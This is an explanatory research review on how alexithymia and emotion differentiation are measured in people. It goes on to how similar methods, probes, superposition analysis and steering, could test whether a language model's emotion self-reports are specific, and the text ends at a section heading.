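People can still know that they lack an ability. Colour-blind people usually know that they confuse red and green, because others have pointed out their mistakes. One item on the Toronto scale, "People tell me to describe my feelings more", draws on this kind of evidence. But other people can see colours for themselves, whereas they have to guess at someone's feelings, so they will correct mistakes about feelings less often and less reliably.

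### Alexithymia or distress?

The correlations with distress in the table could arise even if the scale measured alexithymia perfectly, because people who don't understand their feelings may become distressed as a result, and distress may make feelings harder to identify. But distressed people may also be more inclined to agree with any unfavourable statement about themselves, which would produce a correlation too. And people who are rarely upset have little reason to say that they confuse sadness, fear and anger when upset, so they will tend to get good scores on the Toronto scale, even though an ICC may make them look undifferentiated.

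David Preece, who led the development of the PAQ, and his colleagues argue that the Toronto scale partly measures distress. They used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scales by a few underlying factors. A scale's loading on a factor is a measure of how strongly it depends on that factor. In a sample of 508 US adults, they found an alexithymia factor and a distress factor. The Toronto subscale for difficulty identifying feelings loaded 0.50 on the distress factor, while the PAQ subscales loaded only on the alexithymia factor. The BVAQ also distinguished alexithymia from distress in earlier Australian samples.

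Bagby and colleagues, who include two of the Toronto scale's developers, reply that the overlap largely disappears when researchers analyse single items instead of subscales. In earlier studies with 3,561 participants in total, the scale's items mostly formed their own factors, separate from items about depression, anxiety or bodily complaints. Preece and colleagues themselves found no overlap when they analysed the seven items on identifying feelings together with the distress items. They answer that an analysis of items can miss general distress, because it appears only at a higher level, as what depression, anxiety and stress have in common.

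The Toronto group also considers the overlap inconsistent, because the loading on distress was −0.51 in one of the three Australian samples but 0.46 and 0.42 in the others. This argument is weak because the sign of a factor is arbitrary. In the sample with the negative loading, the distress factor also correlated negatively with alexithymia, at −0.40, so the factor was probably reversed. If so, the three results agree closely.

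In their own sample, Bagby and colleagues found a loading of only 0.05 on a distress factor, which they present as a failure to replicate the overlap. However, the three distress subscales also had loadings of 0.57 to 0.65 on the other factor, where all the alexithymia subscales loaded too, so that factor could have captured any variance that alexithymia and distress share. They report using a rotation that allows factors to correlate, which would normally separate the two groups of scales. But the published loadings appear to be unrotated, because each subscale's squared loadings add up to the share of its variance that the factors explain, as they would for uncorrelated factors. If one axis runs through the distress subscales and the other through the PAQ subscales for identifying and describing feelings, the Toronto subscale has a loading of about 0.27 on distress, and no other alexithymia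 subscale exceeds 0.07. Some overlap therefore remains, though less than in the study of 508 adults.

Studies that tested patients repeatedly during treatment provide better evidence for the Toronto scale. Average scores tend to fall somewhat as symptoms improve, but the patients who scored highest at first usually still score highest weeks or years later. Passing distress could not explain this stable ranking, although a lasting tendency to become distressed could.

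Mortezaei, McIntyre and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Discriminant Validity of the 20-Item Toronto Alexithymia Scale*, tested whether the scale predicts anything that distress does not. In 661 of the same US adults, they first used depression, anxiety and stress to predict five questionnaire measures of emotion regulation, then added the three Toronto subscales. The subscales explained a further 2% to 11% of the variance, which was statistically reliable but below the 15% that the researchers cite as a benchmark for clinical importance. The 11% was for a questionnaire that has its own subscales for lack of emotional awareness and clarity, so part of that gain may come from asking similar questions twice. The subscale for difficulty identifying feelings lost more of its predictive value than the other two when the researchers controlled for distress.

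The relation between alexithymia and distress may also depend on how researchers measure emotion. Suslow and Donges (2017), in *Alexithymia Components Are Differentially Related to Explicit Negative Affect*, found that alexithymia was related to the negative emotion people reported but not to an indirect measure of it. This could be because people answer alexithymia and mood questionnaires in a similar style, but the indirect measure may also be less sensitive.

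### Interviews and observers

Researchers developed the Toronto Structured Interview for Alexithymia to reduce reliance on self-rating. The interviewer asks 24 questions, requests more information after each, and scores the answer from 0 to 2. Someone who claims always to know what they feel but cannot give an example can still receive a high score. The interview has four subscales of six questions, one of them on imagination. *Multi-Method Approach in the Assessment of Alexithymia in Patients With Scleroderma* reports that the total score had an alpha of 0.86 in the original study and a correlation of 0.67 between two interviews with the same people. The interview has no agreed cut-off score.

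An interviewer still depends on what people say about themselves. Other measures, such as the 33-item Observer Alexithymia Scale, use the judgement of someone who knows the person. In *Alexithymia and Impaired Mentalization*, participants filled in the TAS-20 about themselves, and informants filled it in about them. A spouse or friend can notice that someone never talks about feelings, but cannot easily tell whether that person is unable to identify them or prefers to keep them private.

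### The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS) measures how people describe emotions, rather than how well they think they can describe them. Participants read 20 short scenes involving themselves and another person, and write how each of them would feel. Lane and Smith (2021), in *Levels of Emotional Awareness*, trace the theory behind the scale to Piaget's account of how children's thinking develops. In this theory, people progress from noticing bodily sensations and impulses to recognising single emotions, then mixtures of emotions, and finally different mixtures in themselves and others.

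In one scene, a boss tells the participant that their work was excellent. Raters score the answers using a glossary. "My face would get warm" would score 1, "I'd feel good" 2, "I'd feel proud" 3, and "I'd feel proud but nervous about the next project" 4. The scene as a whole would score 5 if the participant also described a different mixture of feelings in the boss. The highest possible total is 100.

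Lane and Smith point out that the LEAS measures how differentiated the descriptions are, not whether they are accurate. A participant who would feel only relief could score 4 by writing about pride and nervousness. The scenes are also imaginary, so the LEAS cannot test whether someone can identify a feeling while having it.

Maroti and colleagues combined 28 samples, totalling 2,857 people who had completed both the LEAS and the TAS-20. The average correlation between the two scores was −0.12, which corresponds to about 1.5% of the variance, and it became slightly weaker after a correction for publication bias. If both measured the ability to identify and describe feelings, the negative correlation should have been much stronger. It did not differ reliably between healthy people, psychiatric patients and patients with medical conditions. Random error in the two measures explains little of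 the weakness, since correcting for it with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.81 strengthens the correlation only to about −0.14.

Part of the explanation is that the two instruments do not measure exactly the same things. The LEAS does not measure externally oriented thinking, and its scores may depend on vocabulary and on how much people bother to write. But in the US sample, the Toronto scale correlated at 0.57 with the distress questionnaire, far more strongly than with the LEAS. Campbell and Fiske warned about this pattern, and it fits the view that alexithymia questionnaires measure people's opinions of themselves more than their skill.

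### Alexithymia and emotion differentiation

People with high alexithymia scores tend to have lower emotion differentiation. *Negative emotion differentiation*, a set of three correlational studies from 2014, found this relation for negative emotions. In a later experiment, Díaz and Prinz recruited 148 people online and showed them 12 pictures chosen to evoke mainly fear, anger, disgust or sadness, such as a snake or a dirty fridge. About half of the participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid, angry, disgusted and sad each picture made them feel.

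The researchers calculated a score for each picture instead of an ICC. They subtracted the average of the three lower ratings from the highest rating and divided the result by the average of all four, then averaged the scores over the pictures. Ratings of 80, 20, 10 and 10 give a score of 2.2, while ratings of 80, 70, 70 and 60 give 0.2. The averaged score correlated at −0.42 with the TAS-20 total and at −0.52 with difficulty identifying feelings. An accurately reported mixture of emotions counts as poor differentiation on this index, but that matters less with pictures chosen to evoke a single emotion.

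The other half of the participants rated how dangerous, offensive, foul and irrevocably lost the things in the pictures were. People with higher alexithymia scores also made less distinct judgements (a correlation of −0.42). Díaz and Prinz take this as evidence that people rely on their emotions to tell such judgements apart. A simpler possibility is that some participants gave similar numbers to any set of questions. Careless participants who did this could produce both correlations, because choosing the middle answer to every TAS-20 item gives a total of 60, well above the sample's average of 45.

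In a second experiment with 296 people from a different recruitment service, the correlation between alexithymia and distinct judgements fell to −0.16. That experiment did not include emotion ratings, so it is unclear whether the correlation with emotion differentiation would also have fallen. *Individual differences in alexithymia modulate cognition-emotion interactions in daily life ongoing experiences*, an experience-sampling study, found that signs of careless or restricted answering were largely similar in people with low and high alexithymia, which is some evidence against carelessness as a general explanation.

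Even if the correlation of −0.42 is accurate, the two measures share only about 18% of their variance. Many people must therefore believe that they confuse their feelings but give distinct ratings, or believe that they know their feelings but give ratings that rise and fall together. Someone who often wonders whether they are disappointed or resentful may score high on the Toronto scale and still separate anger from fear well on a slider. Nook similarly notes that researchers have not shown that questionnaires asking people how well they differentiate their emotions agree with the ICC. A high alexithymia score is therefore weak evidence that a particular person's emotion ratings are unspecific.

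### Emotional awareness tests given to language models

Researchers have also given the LEAS to language models. *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, 2023) tested two early versions of ChatGPT a month apart. ChatGPT scored 85 and then 98 out of 100, compared with averages of 56 for men and 59 for women in a French sample. Two psychologists judged that the emotions it described fitted the scenes very well. It also scored 24 out of 25 on five new scenes that could not have been in its training data. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97.

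These scores measure knowledge of how people tend to feel. Elyoseph and colleagues replaced "you" in the scenes with "human" because they held that ChatGPT cannot have or report emotions of its own. With this wording, none of its answers were self-reports. *The plasticity of ChatGPT's mentalizing abilities* used the same method with "human with borderline personality disorder". The scoring also suits a chatbot's style, since an answer that lists several plausible emotions for each person earns full marks. Even if the scenes said "you", the model would still be describing an imaginary situation, and it could get a perfect score without any access to its own internal states.

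## Whether indistinct reports in people come from indistinct states

A person may report feelings indistinctly because the feelings are alike, or because the feelings differ but the person cannot tell them apart or has no separate words for them. Ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers have compared people's reports with heart activity, breathing, sweating, electrical activity in the brain and the thickness of the cortex.

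### What theories of emotion predict

Basic-emotion theories hold that specialised brain circuits produce fear, anger and a few other emotions. If so, the emotions are distinct before anyone names them, and each should have a recognisable pattern in the body whatever the person's vocabulary. People would then give indistinct reports mainly because they have trouble identifying or naming what they feel.

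Constructionist theories hold that the brain makes emotions out of more general ingredients. One is core affect, the feeling of being comfortable or uncomfortable, activated or calm. Another is knowledge of emotion concepts, which gives that feeling a meaning. A pounding heart can be felt as happiness at the sight of a lover or as exhaustion in a race. On this view, people with crude concepts have crude emotions, and the body may respond quite differently in two instances of anger. Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, note that studies have found more bodily variation within categories such as anger and fear than researchers expected. This is evidence against a fixed bodily pattern for each emotion, but not against distinct brain circuits.

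If concepts help to create an emotion, poor access to it and a lack of distinctness in it are not fully separate explanations for indistinct reports. But bodily states could still be more distinct than emotions. Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the relationship between emotional granularity and cardiorespiratory physiological activity*, suggest that people with few emotion concepts may be unable to make sense of varied bodily sensations, and so experience only a general level of pleasantness and activation. Varied bodily activity with indistinct reports would therefore fit both theories.

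### Differentiation, the body and the brain

Hoemann and colleagues had heart monitor data from the 50 adults whose differentiation rose over two weeks of reporting. From these data they derived the time between heartbeats, how much it varied with breathing, the breathing rate, and the delay between the electrical signal for a heartbeat and the opening of the aortic valve. For each person, an algorithm grouped the periods of sitting still without a prompt into clusters with similar measurements. Among the 41 people who remained after the researchers removed six outliers, those with higher differentiation had more clusters, but differentiation explained only 7% of the variance in the number of clusters. The reported p-value of 0.02 is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.045.

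These clusters describe quiet moments, so they provide little evidence about whether anger and fear differ in the body. Hoemann and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may also reflect how varied people's days are. In the three studies of *Emotional granularity is associated with daily experiential diversity*, people who described a more varied and balanced set of activities and settings also differentiated negative emotions better. Someone who spends the day in meetings, at the gym and with friends could have more bodily patterns and more distinct feelings than someone who stays at a desk, without being any better at observing them.

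A second analysis addressed the question more directly. For each person, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from changes in heart activity just before the prompt which of the person's three most frequent emotion words they had used. The classifiers tended to be more accurate for people with higher differentiation, but only 27 people remained in this analysis and the result was not significant (p ≤ 0.07). Even a significant result would have been ambiguous, because a classifier will fail if a person's bodily states are alike or if the states are distinct but the person uses the words inconsistently.

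Lee, Lindquist and Nam (2017), in *Emotional Granularity Effects on Event-Related Brain Potentials during Affective Picture Processing*, tested whether differentiation is only a matter of labelling. They had 33 students rate 20 emotions for episodes from an earlier day, then recorded electrical activity from their scalps while they looked at pictures meant to evoke awe, excitement, fear, disgust or no emotion. Differentiation was related to the size of the brain response 60 to 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, before anyone could have named a feeling, and again at about 280 and 555 milliseconds. When the students later chose one of five words for each picture, those with low differentiation made much the same choices as those with high differentiation, so they did not lack the words.

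The brain responses are weaker evidence than they seem. The three effects concern the average response to all the pictures, so they do not show that fear and disgust produce more similar activity in people with low differentiation. Lee and colleagues also found that differentiation was related to how responses varied between types of picture, but they had not predicted this. One such effect began within 30 milliseconds, and they attribute this to anticipation because pictures of the same type came in blocks. The published p-values also fit an analysis of 660 observations, one for each combination of person, brain region and picture type, instead of 33 people. Treating these observations as independent would exaggerate the evidence for any difference between people.

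Brain anatomy might show whether people with low differentiation lack emotion concepts or have trouble choosing among them. In *Higher emotional granularity relates to greater inferior frontal cortex cortical thickness*, Lukic, Kosik and colleagues (2023) had 58 healthy adults aged 62 to 84 rate 13 emotions each day for eight weeks. Those with higher differentiation had a thicker lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area that helps select among competing concepts. Differentiation was unrelated to the thickness of the anterior temporal lobes and angular gyri, which help store concepts.

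Lukic and colleagues conclude that selecting concepts may be what matters. However, their main index combined positive and negative emotions, so it partly measured whether people can tell good feelings from bad ones. The relation was weaker when they calculated the index separately for positive and negative emotions. Healthy older people may also all know enough about emotions that differences in their stored knowledge have little effect. If selecting an emotion concept draws on general executive functions, the near-zero correlations Schmitt and colleagues found are evidence against the selection explanation.

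Ventura-Bort, Wendt and Weymar (2021), in *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization*, gave 131 people questionnaires about how they perceive their bodies and emotions. Most of them also rated their emotions in recent episodes and in response to pictures. People who believed that they sensed their bodies and emotions accurately distinguished better between negative emotions in the recalled episodes (a standardised coefficient of 0.27), while those who paid more attention to their bodies and emotions distinguished less well between them (−0.31). Neither relation appeared with the pictures. Like alexithymia questionnaires, these questionnaires measured people's beliefs about their perception rather than its accuracy.

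### Explanations of alexithymia

According to *Alexithymia* (Luminet and Nielson, 2024), people who have difficulty identifying their feelings mainly experience undifferentiated distress in stressful situations. One explanation is that their emotional responses are blunted, which leaves them little to identify. *Reduced anticipation of negative emotional events in alexithymia* describes an experiment on learned fear in which people with high alexithymia had a weaker bodily response while anticipating an unpleasant event, although they reported as much fear and anxiety as others. But some studies have found normal bodily responses, and others stronger ones.

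Hickman, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *Skin Conductance as an Index of Alexithymic Traits in the General Population*, measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, in 35 people as they looked at 60 pictures. People with higher average conductance had higher alexithymia scores, even after the researchers adjusted for autistic traits. The average included neutral pictures, so it may reflect general arousal more than responses to emotion, but in either case the result is the opposite of what we would expect from blunting.

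Another explanation is decoupling, in which the body responds but the person's report does not reflect that response. Some researchers compare alexithymia to blindsight, in which people respond to objects they do not consciously see. Hickman and colleagues describe a study by Gaigg and colleagues in which people with higher alexithymia scores showed a weaker correlation between skin conductance and the arousal they reported. Half of the participants were autistic. In *Emotion response disconcordance among trauma-exposed adults*, alexithymia was unrelated to the skin response itself, but it was related to how the match between response and report changed when participants went from a neutral script to one about trauma.

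Hickman and colleagues found no relation in their sample between alexithymia and how well reported arousal matched skin conductance. But the average correlation between the two measures was only 0.05. Individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.16, and chance alone would produce about 0.13 with 60 pictures, so there was little real variation for alexithymia to explain. Results also differ in direction across studies, and a theory that allows both directions is hard to refute. *Alexithymia modulates the experience of the rubber hand illusion* notes that people with alexithymia overstate their bodily responses in some studies and understate them in others.

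Skin conductance has a more basic limitation, because it measures arousal and cannot distinguish fear from anger. Someone could report their arousal perfectly and still confuse the two emotions, so tests of decoupling provide little evidence about specificity.

In *Alexithymia*, Brewer, Cook and Bird (2016) propose a broader problem with interoception, the perception of the body's internal state. People who misread hunger, heat and fatigue as well as emotions may also confuse these states with one another. The researchers asked 208 people how similar each of six emotions felt to each of 12 bodily states, such as anger to feeling hot or sadness to hunger. People with higher alexithymia scores tended to rate the emotions and bodily states as more similar (a correlation of 0.43).

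This questionnaire asks directly about overlap, but the answers are still self-reports. People with alexithymia gave higher similarity ratings overall, averaging 3.05 out of 7 compared with 2.22 for others, but the pattern of which emotions resembled which bodily states did not differ significantly between the groups. People with alexithymia may experience all these states as more alike, but a habit of choosing higher numbers would produce the same result, because all 72 questions had the same form.

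Tests of performance provide less support. *Alexithymia and Alcohol Use* describes a meta-analysis by Trevisan and colleagues that found no overall relation between alexithymia and how accurately people perceive their bodies. Of the 32 studies of accuracy, 28 used heartbeat tasks, whose validity is disputed, partly because people can guess the number of beats from what they know about heart rates. In *Alexithymia Is Associated With a Multidomain, Multidimensional Failure of Interoception*, Murphy, Catmur and Bird (2017) used new tests that did not involve the heart, and argue from the results that alexithymia is associated with difficulties in several kinds of bodily perception.

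Questionnaire results depend on what the questionnaire asks. Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis*, combined 32 studies and found that people with higher alexithymia scores considered themselves less accurate at perceiving their bodies but reported paying more attention to bodily sensations. A simple loss of signals from the body does not easily explain this combination. *Clarifying the relationship between alexithymia and subjective interoception* argues for the weaker claim that poor interoception predicts alexithymia but is not the same thing, since it does not clearly explain externally oriented thinking.

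### Emotion words and concepts

Luminet and Nielson also describe a language hypothesis, in which people struggle to identify feelings because their emotion concepts are weakly formed, and struggle to describe feelings because they use language poorly in social settings. In a review they cite, 15 of 16 studies found language difficulties in people with alexithymia, at least in emotional contexts. But the causation could run the other way, because a child who rarely notices distinct feelings has less reason to learn words for them.

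People who have lost concepts offer a stronger test. Semantic dementia gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. In 2014, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues asked three patients with the disease to sort photographs of faces by emotion. The patients separated pleasant faces from unpleasant ones but did not separate angry, disgusted, fearful and sad faces, even though the task did not require emotion words. This supports the constructionist claim that people need concepts to perceive specific emotions. But the patients were judging other people's faces, so the experiment does not show that their own anger and fear had become alike.

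If vocabulary is the main limit, children should differentiate emotions better as they learn more words. But in the 2018 study of 5- to 25-year-olds, differentiation fell before age 15. This may be because learning that emotions can occur together at first makes children's reports less distinct. All the participants rated the same five emotions, so the study tested how they applied familiar words more than how many words they knew.

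None of these studies directly measures the emotion a person reports. Researchers infer it from sweat, heartbeats or brain activity, and to learn which signals indicate fear, they must either ask the person or assume that a picture meant to frighten them did so. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* gives the example of a puppy video, which an experimenter would label as happy but which might upset someone whose pet has just died. If researchers use the person's own labels instead, the measurement is no longer independent of the report.

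### Applying these methods to language models

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, so they do not need an indirect signal such as sweat, but they still have to decide which activations constitute the state. They could compare probes fitted to labelled examples with clusters found without labels, as researchers have done with human data. If happy and focused moments fall into separate clusters, the distinction does not depend entirely on the labels researchers chose.

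*Understanding Of Emotion* (2024) recommends prompting people when their bodily activity changes, because random prompts tend to miss rare, intense emotions. Researchers could likewise ask a model for ratings when its happiness score changes sharply but its focus score does not. If the model's reports are specific, only its happiness rating should change. Researchers would also need ratings from random moments, because selecting large changes can make the correlation between ratings and probe scores look stronger than it usually is.

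The students who chose suitable words for pictures despite low differentiation suggest another test. Researchers could ask a model to choose one word for its state on some occasions and to rate each state separately on others. If its chosen word matched the probe readings but its ratings did not, the blurring would probably come from how it uses the scale. Researchers can also restart a model from exactly the same state of the conversation before each question, which they cannot do with a person, so that one answer does not influence the next.

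The comparison between people and language models fails for explanations that involve the body, because a language model has no heartbeat or hunger to misread, and a computation that reads earlier activations is only loosely like interoception. A shortage of words is also unlikely to explain blurred ratings in a model like ChatGPT, which scored close to the maximum on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS).

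The independent measures have opposite weaknesses. Heart activity does not depend on emotion words, but it distinguishes poorly between emotions. A probe can distinguish happiness from focus, but if it was fitted to answers the model wrote on instruction, it may reflect the model's knowledge of those words. Most of the human studies also compare dozens of people who differentiate their emotions to different degrees. Researchers have far fewer language models to compare, and many share training data and methods, so a correlation across models would be much weaker evidence than one across the same number of people.

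## What overlapping representations allow a report to separate, in theory

A language model may represent sadness and anger along overlapping directions, and its report of one may then partly reflect the other. How much it does depends on how the model turns its activations into an answer. Algebra shows that a report can still be specific to one emotion unless the directions coincide, although the overlap makes the report more sensitive to noise.

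### Why networks use overlapping directions

LLaMA 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions in its activation space can be mutually perpendicular. The model probably represents far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposes that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which it calls superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so allowing small overlaps makes room for many more features.

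Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. When one is active, the others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active at once.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature makes each neighbour look about a third as active. The networks reduced this interference with a threshold that cut small values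 to zero. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far such results apply to real networks.

Emotions are correlated features, since a text about a sad person is often about an angry one too. When two features tended to occur together, the small networks gave them perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, they placed the directions side by side. With even less, they stored only what the two features had in common and lost the difference between them.

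In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that representations overlapped more when the data had realistic correlations. They trained networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words on related subjects formed clusters, especially when the compression was severe or the training penalised large weights. Interference between related words was often useful. For example, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. When the network had more dimensions, the directions of related words were closer to perpendicular.

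Some measured overlap may come from the measuring tool. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a sparse autoencoder merges correlated features if it has fewer directions than the model has features. Probes built from averages have a similar problem. If answers written to sound happy also sound more interested, the happiness probe will contain some of the direction for interest, and the happiness and interest probes will overlap more than the underlying directions do.

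### Reading one of two overlapping states

Suppose that an activation h contains sadness of strength a₁ along the direction v₁, and anger of strength a₂ along v₂:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + noise

Both directions have length one, and their cosine is c. The noise stands for everything else in the activation and, for simplicity, has the same variance in every direction. The easiest way to read the sadness is to project h onto its direction:

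h · v₁ = a₁ + c·a₂ + noise

The largest cosine among Martorell and Bianchi's probes was 0.54. At that cosine, an activation with an anger of 1 and no sadness gives a sadness reading of 0.54.

A different readout removes the anger:

u₁ = (v₁ − c·v₂) / (1 − c²)

The product of u₁ with v₁ is (1 − c²)/(1 − c²) = 1, so u₁ registers sadness at full strength. Its product with v₂ is (c − c)/(1 − c²) = 0, so anger has no effect on it. However, the squared length of u₁ is 1/(1 − c²), and the noise variance grows by the same factor. In regression, this is called the variance inflation factor, and it measures how much correlation between two variables increases the variance of their estimated separate effects.

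Plain projections also make independent states look correlated. If sadness and anger are independent and equally variable, and there is no noise, their projections each have a variance proportional to 1 + c² and a covariance proportional to 2c, so the projections correlate at 2c/(1 + c²).

| Cosine (c) | Sadness reading when only anger is present, at strength 1 | Correlation between plain projections of independent states | Noise variance after correction, relative to a plain projection |
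|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 10.3 |

A moderate overlap can thus produce a very high correlation between reports on unrelated states, even though correcting for it adds little noise. If the noise varied independently from token to token, averaging over 41% more tokens would offset the added noise at a cosine of 0.54. At 0.95, it would take about ten times as many tokens. Overlapping representations were separable in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained. No two months of the year had perpendicular directions, but a linear readout still recovered 98% of the variance in which months a passage mentioned.

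If the directions coincide, h contains only the sum of the two states, and no readout can separate them. Exactly opposite directions are less of a problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of two features that are either present or absent and share one axis. One makes the value positive and the other makes it negative. A linear readout recovers at most half of the variance in each feature, but a rule that takes positive values as one feature and negative values as the other fails only when both are present.

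Partial correction is sometimes more accurate than full correction. If the noise is as variable as the states, the linear readout with the smallest average error subtracts half as much of the anger projection as full correction does. At a cosine of 0.54, anger then still affects the sadness reading about a third as much as sadness does. Some blurring is therefore expected even from a model trained to report each state as accurately as possible.

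Real activations contain many more than two states. A linear readout can still remove any fixed set of them if none of their directions is a combination of the others, so Martorell and Bianchi's four concepts pose no difficulty in principle. It cannot do this for every feature in superposition, because there are more features than dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that reading features linearly requires more than storing them linearly. If one linear readout has to work for every combination of active features, the number of dimensions it needs grows with nearly the square of how many are active at once. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for typical inputs, as opposed to the worst case, it is enough for the number of dimensions to grow in proportion to the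 number of active features.

A corrected readout exists mathematically, but a model would still have to learn it. Fitting a probe can produce one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted 150 probes to distinguish two classes of activations in two models. The probes' weights pointed well away from the direction along which the classes differed, with median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23, because a probe can use some dimensions only to cancel noise. The weights also varied more than that direction did when the training questions changed, which suggests that such corrections are harder to learn from limited data. A model's later layers could learn similar weights, but ordinary training on text may not reinforce such corrections in the model's reports about its own state.

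### How overlap can help

Overlap makes the sum of two states easier to estimate and the difference between them harder. If c is the cosine between their directions, then with corrected readouts the noise variance is 2/(1 + c) times that of a single projection for the sum, and 2/(1 − c) times for the difference. Both ratios equal 2 when the directions are perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.54, the ratios are 1.30 for the sum and 4.35 for the difference, and at 0.95 they are 1.03 and 40. A model with highly entangled directions for sadness and anger could therefore report reliably how bad its state was but not which of the two it was, much as people with low emotion differentiation do.

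LLaMA 3.1 8B seems to organise emotions along coarse axes of this kind. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had it rate six emotions after every sentence of short stories, then used the ratings to place the emotions on a map. Distances on this map correlated at 0.93 with distances based on people's ratings of the valence and arousal of emotion words. The model was judging stories, though, so this does not show that its self-reports have the same structure.

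A shared axis can also help with monitoring. At a cosine of 0.54, a probe fitted only to examples of sadness responds to anger about half as strongly as to sadness. Someone watching for any sign of distress could use this probe to detect states they had no labelled examples of, but not to identify them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that some overlap may also be inherent in the concepts, since toxic text usually has negative sentiment.

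If sadness and anger usually occur together, each is evidence of the other, so a sadness report that draws on both will be more accurate on average, just as the surrounding words helped to reconstruct "Beatles". But it will tend to be wrong when only one is present, which is when specificity matters. A readout can therefore gain convergent validity while losing discriminant validity.

### Separating the causes of blurring

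Ratings of different states can move together because the states themselves covary or because the readout doesn't correct for overlap between their representations. They can also move together because the model has a tendency that affects all its answers, such as choosing high numbers, or because it gives whatever answer usually fits such a question or conversation, without using its state.

Steering can test for an uncorrected readout. Adding the sadness direction, v₁, to the activations raises the plain projection for anger c times as much as the one for sadness. Adding v₁ − c·v₂, the part of v₁ perpendicular to the anger direction, leaves the anger projection unchanged. If adding v₁ raises anger ratings but adding v₁ − c·v₂ does not, an uncorrected readout is the likely cause.

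In *PERSONA*, the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. Strong steering along "nervous" raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4, or 18% as much. Plain projections would have given 60%, so the scores do not behave like plain projections, although the comparison is rough because nervousness was already close to 100.

Bigelow and colleagues found that steering the model towards sadness raised its ratings of anger in the stories and lowered its ratings of happiness. The effects of steering one emotion on another had a correlation of 0.65 with their distance on the map. An uncorrected readout would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for one because the map came from the model's ratings. Anything that made two ratings move together could have both placed those emotions close together on the map and linked their responses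 to steering.

Steering one state may actually change another, through an association the model has learned. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a model on documents about a fictional character who loves owls and acacia trees. The documents alone did not make the model express either preference. But when the researchers prompted it to prefer owls, it named acacias as its favourite tree in 56% of answers, compared with none for a model not trained on the documents. Steering could bring out such linked behaviours as well. If a model has learned that sad characters are often angry, steering it towards sadness may also move its state towards anger, and a higher anger rating would then be correct. Researchers can check for this by reading a corrected anger probe at a later layer.

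Conversely, directions that barely overlap can have similar effects because they act on a shared tendency. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built steering directions for five traits of a tool-using model. The directions for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools had a cosine of −0.017, but steering along either made the model ask the user for help less often. Yap concludes that all five directions mainly affect whether the model acts independently or defers to the user. Part of the similarity may come from general disruption, since the model used no tools in 70% of scenarios when steered towards risk-taking, compared with 38% without steering. If a similar tendency affected ratings, correcting for the overlap between directions would not make the ratings specific.

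Default guesses should be the least sensitive to steering, because steering changes the activations but not the conversation. The table shows the results expected from each cause acting alone, though several may act at once.

| Cause | Ratings | Probes corrected for overlap | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that covary | Move together about as much as the states do, and separate when the states separate | Scores correlate even before the question, and each rating follows its own probe | Changing one state alone changes only its own rating |
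| Uncorrected readout | Correlate more than the states do, especially for concepts with a high cosine | Scores can be distinct, but each rating also follows the probes of overlapping concepts | Changes the ratings of other concepts in proportion to the cosine, until researchers remove the overlap from the steering direction |
| Tendency shared by all answers | All move together, including ratings of unrelated things such as the length of an answer | A probe for the tendency predicts every rating, and the concept probes add little | Any direction that affects the tendency changes all the ratings, whatever the cosines |
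| Default guesses | Cluster on a few usual answers or follow what the conversation suggests | Ratings do not follow the probes when conversations are alike | Ratings hardly change, and the model names the same few concepts whichever one researchers plant |

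## How far emotion representations overlap in language models

If a language model reports its state through plain projections onto its emotion directions, the overlap between those directions determines how much the reports blur together. The largest set of measurements comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built a direction, or emotion vector, for each of 171 emotion words. The vectors differ most in how pleasant the emotion is, but those for anger, fear and sadness are also distinct from one another.

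### The 171 emotion vectors

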